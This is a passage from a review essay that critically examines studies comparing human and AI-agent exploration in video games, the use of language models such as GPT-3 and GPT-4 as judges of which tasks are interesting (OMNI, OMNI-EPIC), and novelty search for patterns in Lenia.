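A single rating also can't show how long interest lasts. *The stream of experience when watching artistic movies* had people rate films continuously as they watched, which can reveal interest rising before a moment of insight. Martinez and colleagues collected one rating at the end of each clip. They scored the clips with a model that had stopped learning, so a domino clip earned the same reward whether it came first or hundredth. The participants may well have grown tired of dominoes by the hundredth clip,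 but they saw the clips in random order, so any boredom would have spread evenly across the clips and disappeared from the averages.

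## Human players and curious agents in the same video games

Unlike clips and photographs, video games let people act, so researchers can compare their play with that of curious agents.

### Counting shared screens

Matusch, Ba and Hafner made the first large comparison of this kind in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020). They collected 2.1 billion steps of play from seven agents in three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft wood-chopping task. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one learned from the game's own reward. The other four learned from a curiosity reward, either Pathak's prediction error or random network distillation, with or without the game's reward added. Only five of the seven played Minecraft, so there were 26 pairs of agent and game.

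Two full-size game screens are rarely identical, so the researchers shrank each one to a grid of 8 by 8 grey cells and rounded every cell to one of four brightness levels. Two moments of play count as the same screen if all 64 cells match. The researchers did the same with recordings of people, which had about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and 460,000 for Minecraft. An agent's similarity to people is then

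$$S = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}$$

where $A$ is the set of screens the agent reached and $H$ the set that people reached. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It ignores the order of the screens and the time spent on each.

For every agent and game, the researchers also computed three intrinsic measures: input entropy, information gain, and a version of empowerment. Input entropy is high when an agent spreads its time evenly over many screens, so it is closely related to novelty. The version of empowerment covers only the influence an agent actually used and looks only one step ahead.

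| Measure | Correlation with similarity to people | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be better than typical task rewards for getting agents to play like people. Some individual results support this conclusion. In Seaquest, for example, the agent that learned only from the score overlapped with people less than half as much as the random agent did.

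### The agent that did nothing

Part of the correlation comes from how the measures are defined. Suppose people reach 100 screens in a game. An agent that reaches ten screens, all of which people also reached, scores 0.10. An agent that reaches 200 screens, 60 of which people also reached, scores 0.25, even though people never reached most of the screens it saw. Visiting more screens doesn't always raise the score, because screens that people never reached lower it. But an agent that visits very few screens can't score well, and it can't have high input entropy either.

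The agent that did nothing had the lowest similarity to human players and the lowest input entropy in every game, usually by a wide margin. Any measure that distinguishes it from an active agent will therefore correlate with similarity to people.

Recalculating from the published values without this one agent lowers the correlation between input entropy and similarity in Montezuma's Revenge from 0.83 to about 0.05. The correlation between task reward and similarity rises from 0.69 to 0.96, mostly because one remaining agent scored far higher than the rest on both. Averaged over the three Atari games, the correlation with similarity falls from 0.89 to 0.49 for input entropy and from 0.60 to 0.57 for task reward. The difference between 0.49 and 0.57 means little with 18 pairs, but input entropy no longer has the higher correlation. Minecraft has just four active agents, and its similarity scores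 are rounded too coarsely to be much use.

One check in the paper supports its conclusion. When the researchers used a similarity measure that also accounts for how often each screen appeared, the correlation for task reward fell to 0.26, while the correlation for input entropy was still 0.77. However, these figures include the idle agent.

The result for information gain also depends on the formula. In the usual version, an agent keeps learning a little each time it sees the same thing follow from the same action. The correlation between that version and similarity to people was −0.36. Matusch and colleagues preferred a version that counts each such event only once, because these games are nearly deterministic, and its correlation with similarity to people was 0.79. Their reasoning is sensible, but their version is close to a tally of how much an agent has seen. Its correlation with input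 entropy was 0.95.

No agent played much like the recorded players. The highest overlap was 3.5 percent in Breakout and 1.2 percent in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since each agent played 400 times as many frames as the people did. The researchers also didn't know what instructions the players had received, and people trying to beat a high score would visit different screens from people exploring the game.

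### Twenty minutes in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem of instructions by giving players no goal. They used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and fight off monsters. Players also need food, water and sleep, and those who die start again in a new world. Participants watched a short video about the controls and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no score on the screen.

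The researchers recruited 24 adults and 51 children. They excluded anyone who didn't finish a game or got a lot of help from onlookers, as well as children under eight, because the game was too hard for them. This left 26 children. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent on a novelty-based reward, one on entropy and one on a hand-made reward for progress in the game, and added a fourth that acted at random.

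Crafter has a hidden list of achievements, such as making a pickaxe, which the researchers used to score exploration. Adults did better than both curious agents on every score, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar levels. The agent with the hand-made reward beat the curious agents on most scores and roughly matched the adults on achievements per game, but it was rewarded for nearly the same thing that this score measures.

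Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and higher empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues report whether each correlation was statistically significant but not how large it was. In groups this small, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant.

These correlations are hard to interpret because achievements can raise two of the measures directly. The researchers described a player's situation by what the player was facing and carrying, and whether their health or supplies had just gone up. Someone who makes a pickaxe is carrying something new, so every later situation is new and entropy rises whatever the player's motive. Total empowerment is a sum over all the situations a player has been in, so it rises too. Information gain is an average per step, and it falls as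 a player repeats things. A person who kept playing and got further could therefore end up with more entropy, more empowerment and less information gain than someone who gave up early.

The same problem affects a second finding. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more early in exploration and control later. But the curves could take these shapes even if what the player wants never changes. Suppose a player finds new situations at a constant rate, visits them all equally often, and has one bit of empowerment in each. After 50 situations, the entropy is 5.6 bits and the total empowerment is 50 bits. After 200, the entropy is 7.6 bits and the total empowerment is 200 bits.

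An earlier version of the study, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues, 2023), reported that all three measures consistently correlated with success at exploring, in both people and curious agents. The 2025 version no longer reported this for information gain. A change in how the researchers calculated information gain might explain the difference, given how much the choice of formula mattered in the Atari games.

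*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) calls empowerment "a motivation thought to explain human behavior", citing the Crafter study among others. The Crafter data can't establish that empowerment motivates people, because good explorers can have high empowerment even if something else makes them explore.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) shows that rewards for information gain and empowerment can lead to very different behavior. Its simulated agents explored a small grid with slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started because it had enough control there and risked losing it anywhere else. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and died less often. If people do seek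 empowerment in Crafter, something else probably prompts them to explore.

### What players said to themselves

Some of the Crafter players talked to themselves as they played, and their remarks give a little evidence about their motives. Lidayan and colleagues transcribed recordings from 17 children and 23 adults and used the language model GPT-3.5 to flag remarks that expressed a goal or asked a question. They analysed the 10 children and 12 adults who had made at least five remarks.

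Goals made up 21 percent of the children's remarks and 10 percent of the adults'. Children who voiced more goals also unlocked more achievements per game (correlation 0.8), though with ten children the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.95. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they found no such correlation in adults. The 2023 version reported a strong link between children's talk of goals and empowerment.

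Questions made up 12 to 13 percent of remarks in both groups and had no relationship with achievements. This counts slightly against the idea that curiosity drives progress in the game, since a question such as "What does sleep mean?" seems closer to curiosity than a goal such as "I need meat!" But the categories overlap, and the language model counted one player's remark that "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die" as a goal.

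It isn't clear that stating goals helps children explore. Most of the children (77 percent) had played Minecraft before, and a child who already knows that you need a table to make a pickaxe can both state that goal and achieve it. The researchers gave the children no goal, but many probably had their own. A measure of variety or control can't distinguish a child who wants a pickaxe from one who makes it by trying every button.

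### A hundred viewers and a cautious Mario

Another way to compare players is to ask people who looks human. Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, did this for Super Mario Bros. They started from a psychological finding that people are most curious about things they partly understand, and changed Pathak's prediction-error reward so that very large errors earn less. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward for an error $e$ is

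$$r = \begin{cases} e & \text{if } e \le \psi \\ 2\psi - e & \text{if } e > \psi \end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ is a threshold. The reward is highest for an error exactly at the threshold, and falls on either side.

The threshold starts low and rises at every step by the amount the scene has changed, so it should soon be larger than almost any single error. From then on, the formula is the same as Pathak's. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often errors exceeded the threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the training rewarded intermediate surprise.

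All the learning agents also received the game's reward and trained for 50 games on the first level. The researchers then showed 100 people one-minute videos, three of each kind of player, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how human each one looked.

| Player | Median rating of each video | Time to finish | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7, 7, 7 | 96 | 3.7 |
| Cautious curiosity | 7, 7, 7 | 65 | 4 |
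| Game reward only | 5, 6, 7 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Prediction error | 5, 6, 4.5 | 58 | 1 |
| Random | 3, 4, 3 | did not finish | |

(Time is in units of the game's clock; time and mistakes are averages.)

The cautious agent's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the three human players or from those of the agent with no curiosity ($p = 0.16$ in both cases). They did differ significantly from those of the agent rewarded for plain prediction error. The kind of player explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

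Viewers mostly judged players by skill. Of the 133 reasons they gave for thinking a player was human, 59 were about mistakes and 41 about normal speed and reactions. The cautious agent bumped into pipes and bricks about as often as the people did. Its reward seems to have made it look human mainly by making it play worse, and any other handicap might have done the same. On the next three levels, the agent died almost immediately.

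The viewers weren't very good judges, either. For the videos of real people, they gave 44 reasons to think the player was a machine and 36 to think it was human. Some of their judgments depended on what they expected to interest a person. In 39 cases, they took a player for a machine because it ignored the coins, mushrooms and enemies and just ran to the end.

### The same route for different reasons

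A difference between how people and agents play is stronger evidence against a curiosity formula than a similarity is for it, because people and agents can take the same path for different reasons. For example, if an agent rewarded for empowerment stays in its first room while people wander off, empowerment alone doesn't explain why people explore.

Video game designers tend to place new things along the route to a high score, as Burda's team suspected, so players who want points and players who want novelty will often see the same screens. A recording of the route alone can't show whether a human player wanted points or novelty.

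People also go to places that don't interest them, as when they search drawers for lost keys. Neither the Atari comparison nor the Crafter study asked players what they had found interesting. The votes that Brändle and colleagues analysed are better evidence of interest, because players gave them to levels they had just played.

Some evidence links one of the measures, empowerment, to how people feel. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, the journal version of the Crafter study, cites experiments in which adults sought empowerment and empowerment was associated with "flow", the feeling of effortless absorption in a task. Absorption is closer to interest than a list of screens is, but it doesn't always indicate interest, since people can also get absorbed in a slot machine.

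Experiments that separate the motives would be more informative than further correlations. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) does this for novelty, control and empowerment. A wheel of fortune offers variety without control, a light switch offers control with little variety, and a dimmer dial offers both. The study reports that children and adults are sensitive to both variety and control when they decide how to act on a device. Researchers could build a game on the same principle, with one room that changes at random, one with a switch and one with a dial, and ask players afterwards which room they would like to return to.

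## Learnable but boring tasks, and a language model as judge of interest

An agent that seeks learning progress should eventually stop watching a noisy television, but it can still go on learning one trivial task after another. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. Each pattern is new to the agent and soon learned, so the agent keeps earning reward. Learning progress screens out tasks that the agent has mastered or that are far beyond it, but a large enough world still contains countless learnable tasks that hardly anyone would think worth learning.

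Zhang and colleagues doubt that another formula would help, because agents have found ways to exploit the earlier ones. Instead, they use a language model to judge what is interesting, and they call it a model of interestingness. People write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, and a model trained on that writing may have learned the difference.

### How OMNI picks the next task

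An OMNI agent practises one task at a time from a list and is rewarded only for completing that task. Curiosity affects only which tasks the agent practises.

The training program periodically tests the agent on every task. Some tasks are easy to complete by luck, so the program adjusts the agent's success rate $t$ for the success rate $t_0$ of an agent that acts at random, using $(t-t_0)/(1-t_0)$. If random actions succeed 20 percent of the time and the agent succeeds 60 percent, the adjusted rate is 0.5.

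The program keeps two moving averages of these results. The recent average moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, and the gradual average moves a tenth of the way towards the recent one. Learning progress is the gap between them, after an adjustment $f$:

$$LP = \big|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{9p}{1+8p}$$

The adjustment favours tasks the agent has only begun to get right. A gap between success rates of 10 and 20 percent counts as 0.19, while a gap between 80 and 90 percent counts as 0.015. If an agent suddenly goes from always failing at a task to always succeeding, its learning progress jumps to 0.42 at the next test and falls to 0.003 by the fiftieth. The formula ignores whether success is rising or falling, so the agent also returns to a task when it starts to forget it.

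The program then takes the task with the highest success rate, counts it as interesting, and prompts the language model to identify which of the others are boring in comparison. It repeats this with the most successful unlabeled task until every task has a label. For example, if the agent is best at collecting wood, the model labels "collect 2 wood" and the other multiples as boring, and the next interesting task might be "place table". Finally, the program multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001.

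A task counts as interesting unless the language model rejects it. The model mostly judges whether a task is too similar to what the agent can already do, which is only part of what people mean by interest. It doesn't rank the tasks it accepts.

### Fifteen tasks among 1,128

The first test used Crafter, the simplified version of Minecraft from the comparison of people and agents, with monsters and the need for food removed. Zhang and colleagues selected 15 of the game's 22 tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that repeat these, such as "collect N wood" for every N from 2 to 10. They also added 1,023 impossible tasks, at which the agent always failed. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, judged whether tasks were interesting.

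If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 possible tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would devote 86 percent of its practice on these tasks to the boring ones. OMNI's filter would cut that share to 0.6 percent.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All possible tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
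| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 78% |

(Figures are medians of ten runs of 100 million steps each. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 percent of the time.)

The filter clearly helped, and OMNI even learned more of the boring tasks than learning progress alone did, about 68 compared with 46, although it hardly practised them. This is probably because Crafter's tasks build on one another. An agent has to collect wood several times to make better tools, so it learns to collect five pieces without practising that as a separate task.

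This makes "boring" a useful label for training, because the agent can skip boring tasks and still learn many of them. But the improvement in scores is weak evidence that the label matches what people find interesting, because any filter that removed redundant practice should have helped in the same way.

### The designers' own definition of boring

Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves which tasks were interesting and didn't have people rate them. Players might not agree with their choices. For example, some might well prefer collecting ten diamonds to placing a table.

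To check GPT-3's labels, the researchers built an oracle, a hand-written rule that marks the 15 chosen tasks as interesting and everything else as boring. OMNI performed about as well with GPT-3 as with the oracle. This shows only that GPT-3 agreed with the designers closely enough to train a similarly good agent, though the researchers take it as a sign that language models capture key aspects of what people typically find interesting.

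The prompt also helped GPT-3 by including three worked examples, each of which labelled a task the agent had mastered as boring in any quantity. For instance, once the agent could make two iron pickaxes, one example labelled making one, two or three as boring. GPT-3 then had to apply this pattern to other tasks.

A much simpler method produced agents whose performance on this test was statistically indistinguishable from OMNI's. It used a program that turns each task description into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences get similar numbers, and treated tasks in the same cluster as repeats. The language model did better only when the researchers added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The simpler program can give a compound description quite different numbers from earlier tasks even if the agent can already do both halves, while it gives "collect coal"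 and "collect wood" similar numbers.

In BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects, the researchers combined four kinds of instruction into sequences of one to five, making 1,364 tasks. The agent learned one task with random choice, four with learning progress and eight with OMNI, which this time used GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers set the oracle to count only single instructions as interesting, because the agents never learned longer sequences. That standard depends on what the agent is ready to learn, and a person might find the longer sequences more interesting.

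The last test, in a simulated kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed tasks, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks, while agents given random tasks learned two with learning progress and none without it. However, GPT-4 chose tasks for difficulty as well as interest, and most of the random tasks were too hard. Zhang and colleagues also tested each agent only on tasks from its own list. The result shows that GPT-4 can set suitable tasks, but doesn't separate the effect of interest from that of difficulty.

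### Writing new worlds in code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from choosing tasks to creating the environments for them. ("EPIC" stands for "environments programmed in code".) A language model is given descriptions of some tasks that earlier agents have learned or failed, and proposes a new one in plain English. A language model then writes a program for a physics simulator that defines the objects, the reward and a test of success. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.

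A separate model, GPT-4o, then compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The system discards tasks that fail this check and trains a simulated R2D2 robot on the rest. These tasks enter the archive whether or not the robot learns them, so later proposals can build on successes and avoid repeating failures.

The prompt defines interest broadly. A task qualifies if it meets any one of several conditions, such as being new, surprising, fun to watch, useful according to humans, or not too easy for the robot. In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and GPT-4o rejected only one as uninteresting.

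In a longer run of 200 rounds, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that the robot could do every task. The tasks grew more varied, from kicking a ball into a goal to searching a two-storey building for a missing person. In one, the robot must clean up a construction site while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. That task also requires it to pick up bricks, although it can only push things.

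In their human evaluation, Faldor and colleagues asked fifty people to watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting. These judgments matched the automatic success test 72.7 percent of the time.

The evidence about whether the tasks are interesting comes from other language models. Faldor and colleagues measure progress by counting the tasks that are suitably difficult when the system creates them, that it eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting compared with those already solved. OMNI-EPIC's count kept rising for as long as it ran, and was higher than that of a version not prompted to create interesting tasks. But requiring tasks to be rated as interesting didn't change OMNI-EPIC's own count, because the language model gave that rating to every task the robot had learned. This isn't surprising, since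 one language model had proposed the tasks as interesting and another had already screened them.

The researchers also measured the variety of the tasks without relying on a judge of interest. They converted each task's description and code into a point on a map and counted how many regions the tasks covered. Without the request for interesting tasks, the system covered significantly less of the map in the long runs. Asking for interesting tasks therefore seems to produce more variety, though variety in descriptions and code is closer to novelty than to interest.

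Faldor and colleagues also built a game in which people use a keyboard to steer the robot through the generated levels. They recommend it as entertainment but report no player ratings, which would have directly tested whether the language model's judgments of which tasks are interesting match people's.

### Rewards for interesting scenes

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a language model to choose tasks, whereas *SENSEI* (2025) uses one to reward the agent for what it sees. A model that can read images compares pairs of scenes and picks the more interesting one. *SENSEI* turns the ranking into a reward, and the agent learns to predict that reward, so it can estimate how interesting an unfamiliar scene will be without consulting the original model.

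This makes the judge's mistakes matter much more. An agent rewarded for interesting scenes gains from every scene that the judge overrates, whereas an OMNI agent gains nothing by finding a task that GPT-3 overrates, because it is rewarded only for completing tasks. Zhang and colleagues expected Goodhart's law to apply to any model of interestingness. They suggested asking people to correct the model's judgements as often as necessary, much as companies use human feedback to train chatbots, but did not try this.

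They also suggested giving the judge images, so it could detect when an agent is close to peeling an egg but has never succeeded. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) similarly uses models that can read images to inspect how agents behave.

The approach has also spread beyond agents. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) uses a language model to rank the measurements in a dataset by how interesting they would be as a basis for predictions. For predicting whether a room is occupied, the method ranks humidity above carbon dioxide, even though carbon dioxide is a far more accurate predictor, because its usefulness is unsurprising. In a dataset of scientific papers, the method found that a colon in the title makes future citations more likely. This is a rare case in which the designer openly gives up accuracy for interest.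 In OMNI, by contrast, interesting tasks were also meant to make the agent more capable.

### Successors that dropped the judge

Faldor and Cully, two members of the OMNI-EPIC team, later worked on a system that writes game levels without any stated filter for interest, described in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. In that paper, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) describe OMNI-EPIC as good at finding isolated interesting behaviours. They wanted a sequence of levels that would prepare an agent for one difficult game, Craftax, which is a larger relative of Crafter with dungeon floors below the surface.

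Their system, DiCode, has a language model write easier or altered versions of the game. It builds new levels mainly on old ones that have high learnability, defined as

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is zero for levels that the agent always wins or always loses, and highest at $p = 0.5$. After two billion steps, agents trained this way averaged 48.55 points in the original game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They beat one kind of enemy in 15 percent of games, while the alternatives never managed it.

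Most of this advantage depended on information about the agent. When the researchers withheld the agent's results and the earlier level from the language model, leaving it only its own general criteria for a good level, the average fell to 41.12, no better than ordinary training.

Learnability brings back the noisy TV problem, because a level that depends on a coin toss keeps the highest possible score. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding learning progress. They also say that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell useful stepping stones from distracting levels. OMNI was meant to solve a similar problem, but here a level is worthwhile if it helps the agent with Craftax, whether or not people find it interesting.

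*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on the same game without a language model. Its program follows written rules based on the game's recipes, floors and achievements, and starts some practice sessions from progress the agent has already made. Three runs averaged 46.70 points. DiCode averaged 45.88 with a medium-sized language model and beat 46.70 only with its largest one. A language model therefore doesn't seem essential for a game whose rules the designers know well, and much of what it contributes may be knowledge of the game. These results don't show how much a language model's judgment of what is interesting adds in worlds where nobody can write such rules.

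### Interesting to people or useful to the machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but question how far it will generalise. They argue that it in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next. A machine learns differently and starts from different knowledge, so this may not be what would teach the machine most. They add that a language model can't inspect itself to determine what it is ready to learn, and that its judgements of interest may be of little use in fields that people have not explored. They propose that each system instead predict its own future compression progress.

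One of Zhang and colleagues' own tests supports the first part of this objection. They rewrote the Crafter tasks with synonyms, so that "collect wood" also appeared as "gather wood", "harvest wood" and so on. The agent had no knowledge of English and had to learn each wording separately. GPT-3 labelled the synonyms as boring once the agent could do the original task. OMNI then learned 307 of the 630 possible tasks, hardly more than the 302 that learning progress managed alone, while the oracle learned 389. (On the 90 tasks that the researchers counted as interesting, OMNI was still ahead, by 66 to 53.)

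GPT-3's labels were probably right as predictions about people, though Zhang and colleagues treat them as a mistake. Someone who has just collected wood is unlikely to be intrigued by a request to gather some. The oracle labeled the synonyms as interesting, so in this test its labels matched what the machine needed, even though Zhang and colleagues present it as a guide to what people would find interesting.

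The researchers solved the problem by adding a note to the prompt that the agent did not understand synonyms, and OMNI then learned 393 tasks. They could do this because they knew exactly what the agent was missing. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their labels when given data showing that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms, which suggests that a judge could detect some gaps in an agent's understanding from data. Similarly, DiCode's language model helped only when it had information about the agent.

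One could reply that a reward meant to serve people should track what people find interesting. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, argues that an agent exploring mathematics without a fixed goal must know what humans find interesting to produce anything of value. A machine could list true statements forever, but people would want very few of them. The same applies to a program that designs puzzles for people, since a puzzle that depends on telling two almost identical greys apart might teach a neural network a great deal and still be tedious to play.

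The reply is convincing for systems whose products are for people, but it doesn't show that human interest is the best guide to training. If the aim is a more capable agent, human taste is useful only if it improves the results, and the synonym test shows that it can hinder training. OMNI combines both standards by measuring the agent's learning progress and using a language model to judge what people would find interesting. When the two conflict, the interest label almost always determines which task gets more practice, because a boring task would need a thousand times the learning-progress weight of an interesting one to get equal practice.

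Defending a language model as the judge because it tracks what people find interesting requires evidence that it does. Gangloff points out that researchers usually rely on such models' judgments without knowing whether they match what people value. OMNI compared GPT-3's judgments with the paper's own definition of boring, and OMNI-EPIC compared one language model's choices with another's.

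## Searching artificial worlds for patterns people care about

OMNI's designers used a language model to judge which tasks were worth practising. Other researchers still search for novelty but try to change what counts as different. Many of them work with artificial worlds, where simple rules can produce lifelike patterns, and want a program to find the ones people would want to see.

### What counts as different

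Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, an evolutionary method whose only aim is to find something new. The program makes random changes to its candidates, tries them out, and describes how each one behaved with a list of numbers. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones:

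$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i)$$

The most novel candidates produce the next generation, and those above a threshold also enter the archive.

Lehman and Stanley used novelty search to evolve neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. Some dead ends come close to the goal. When the program rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, they got stuck in these dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. Novelty search, which compared robots by where they finished, solved it in 39 of 40 runs.

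This works because a maze has a limited number of places to finish. Suppose a maze has 100 squares and the robot has ten joints, each with ten possible angles. If the program compares final squares, robots soon have to learn to get around the maze to count as new. If it compares joint angles, there are ten billion possible postures, so a robot that took up a new one every second could stay on its starting square for over 300 years without repeating itself.

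A large number of possible behaviours isn't always fatal, though. In another test, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at 200 moments, which gave 400 numbers per robot, and novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They credit their way of evolving networks, which starts with simple ones that can't meander in complicated ways. It probably also helped that all 400 numbers were positions, so a robot still had to move to be different. Removing two of the maze's walls did far more harm. Robots could then finish somewhere new by wandering off outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. (Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2.)

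Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, object that the results of novelty search depend on the beliefs of whoever chooses the features. A more general option they discuss compares what two agents would do in the same situations, but someone still has to choose the situations and decide how much each counts.

Even a search that uses good features can produce results that people find uninteresting. Lehman and Stanley point out that their search could continue after solving the maze and produce endless robots that stop in slightly different places, which a human observer would find underwhelming.

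### Setting goals in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Each cell in Lenia has a level of activity between 0 and 1. Some starting patterns grow into compact blobs that glide like microscopic animals, while others spread into stripes or spirals that fill the grid. The outcome depends on the starting pattern and seven settings. Bert Chan, who introduced Lenia, identified many of the animal-like patterns by hand.

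Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, automated the hunt with goal exploration, a method from robotics. Their program ran 5,000 simulations, the first 1,000 with random settings, and reduced each final pattern to a few features. Every pattern was then a point in a feature space. For each of the remaining 4,000 simulations, the program:

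1. picked a random point in the feature space as its goal
2. found the earlier pattern closest to that goal
3. made random changes to that pattern's settings and ran the simulation again
4. recorded the result, whether or not it was near the goal.

Many of the goals lie outside the region that the program has already reached, so pursuing them leads it to new patterns.

The researchers compared five hand-picked features, such as total activity and asymmetry, with features learned by an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Searching with the learned features produced a greater variety of animals than searching with the hand-picked ones, and about as much variety among the other patterns. Searching with features from an untrained network did no better than choosing settings at random.

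Reinke and colleagues attribute the result to the autoencoder's blurry drawings, which keep a pattern's outline but lose its texture. Animals differ mainly in outline, so they take up a large part of the learned space and many goals fall among them. Patterns that fill the grid, such as stripes, differ mainly in texture. The autoencoder therefore happened to suit people who like animals, and would be less suitable for people who like stripes.

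### Five spaces and one observer

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, tested how much the choice of feature space matters. They ran the same kind of search in five spaces and measured the variety of each search's results in all five. Each search's results varied widely in its own space but little in the others. One space was supposed to describe texture in general, but searching it produced only vertical stripes of every possible width. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the stripes scored as varied but weren't what the designers had in mind.

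HOLMES builds a tree of feature spaces during the search. It starts with one autoencoder. When that network stops improving, the program sorts the patterns into two groups and gives each group a new autoencoder, which can learn what distinguishes the patterns in that group. After 11 splits, the tree has 12 groups at the ends of its branches. At each split, a user can score every current group after looking at a few examples from it, and the program then sets more of its goals in the groups with high scores.

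Without any scores, HOLMES found more variety than random settings did, both among compact patterns and among patterns that fill the grid. A search with a single autoencoder did well only on the compact ones. When scores favoured either kind, HOLMES found even more variety within it. The scoring took very little effort, with an average of about six scores at each of the 11 splits.

However, those scores came from a classifier, not a person. It counted how many patterns of the preferred kind each group contained. A person might get bored or change their mind, but the classifier's scoring rule stayed fixed, and it rewarded patterns that a program could already recognise. The experiment shows that a few consistent scores can steer the search, but it did not test whether people would give such scores or like the results.

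One person took part in a separate experiment to decide how to measure variety. For each space, the program drew 750 random sets of six patterns and showed the person the most and least varied sets, as measured in that space. The person clicked on the set that looked more varied.

| Feature space | Compact patterns | Patterns that fill the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 50 | 20 |
| Outline | 98 | 47 |
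| Activity statistics | 59 | 92 |
| Autoencoder, whole image | 10 | 75 |
| Autoencoder, central patch | 89 | 38 |

(Figures are percentages of agreement with the person over 50 comparisons each, with a "pass" counting as half. Guessing would give 50.)

No space matched this person's judgment for both kinds of pattern. The 10 percent agreement for the whole-image autoencoder means that the person nearly always chose the set it scored as less varied. Reinke and colleagues had measured the variety of their animals mostly with features from an autoencoder of the same design, which casts some doubt on their result. But the result seems to hold up, because a search with a single autoencoder still found a wide variety of compact patterns when Etcheverry and colleagues measured variety by outline, which matched the person's judgment 98 percent of the time.

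Later searches in Lenia have defined their targets in other ways. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), the program searches for patterns that reach a given position without exploding or collapsing. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) builds on Leniabreeder, a system by Faldor and Cully that again learns its features with an autoencoder and needs no human intervention.

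### Learning from judgments of similarity

Instead of choosing between ready-made feature spaces, a program can learn one from people's answers. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, do this for quality diversity, a relative of novelty search that divides the feature space into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. Their method asks which of two items, $x_2$ or $x_3$, is more like a third, $x_1$. If the answer is $x_2$, training reduces

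$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the position of item $x_i$ in the learned space, $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once $x_3$ is farther from $x_1$ than $x_2$ is, by at least the margin. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns features from people's answers to use in a quality-diversity search.

One of the tests by Ding and colleagues resembles the twitching robot. An arm has ten joints, and the variety that matters is in where its hand ends up. A program gave the search feedback by comparing hand positions. After 1,000 answers from the program, the search's final collection filled 60 percent of a grid of hand positions. The best method that learned features without feedback filled 20 percent, and a search that used hand position directly filled 80 percent. Counting everything the searches came across, the figures were 77,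 63 and 80 percent. In a maze, with 200 simulated answers, the final collection covered 27 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best method without feedback and 53 percent for a search that used the true measure directly.

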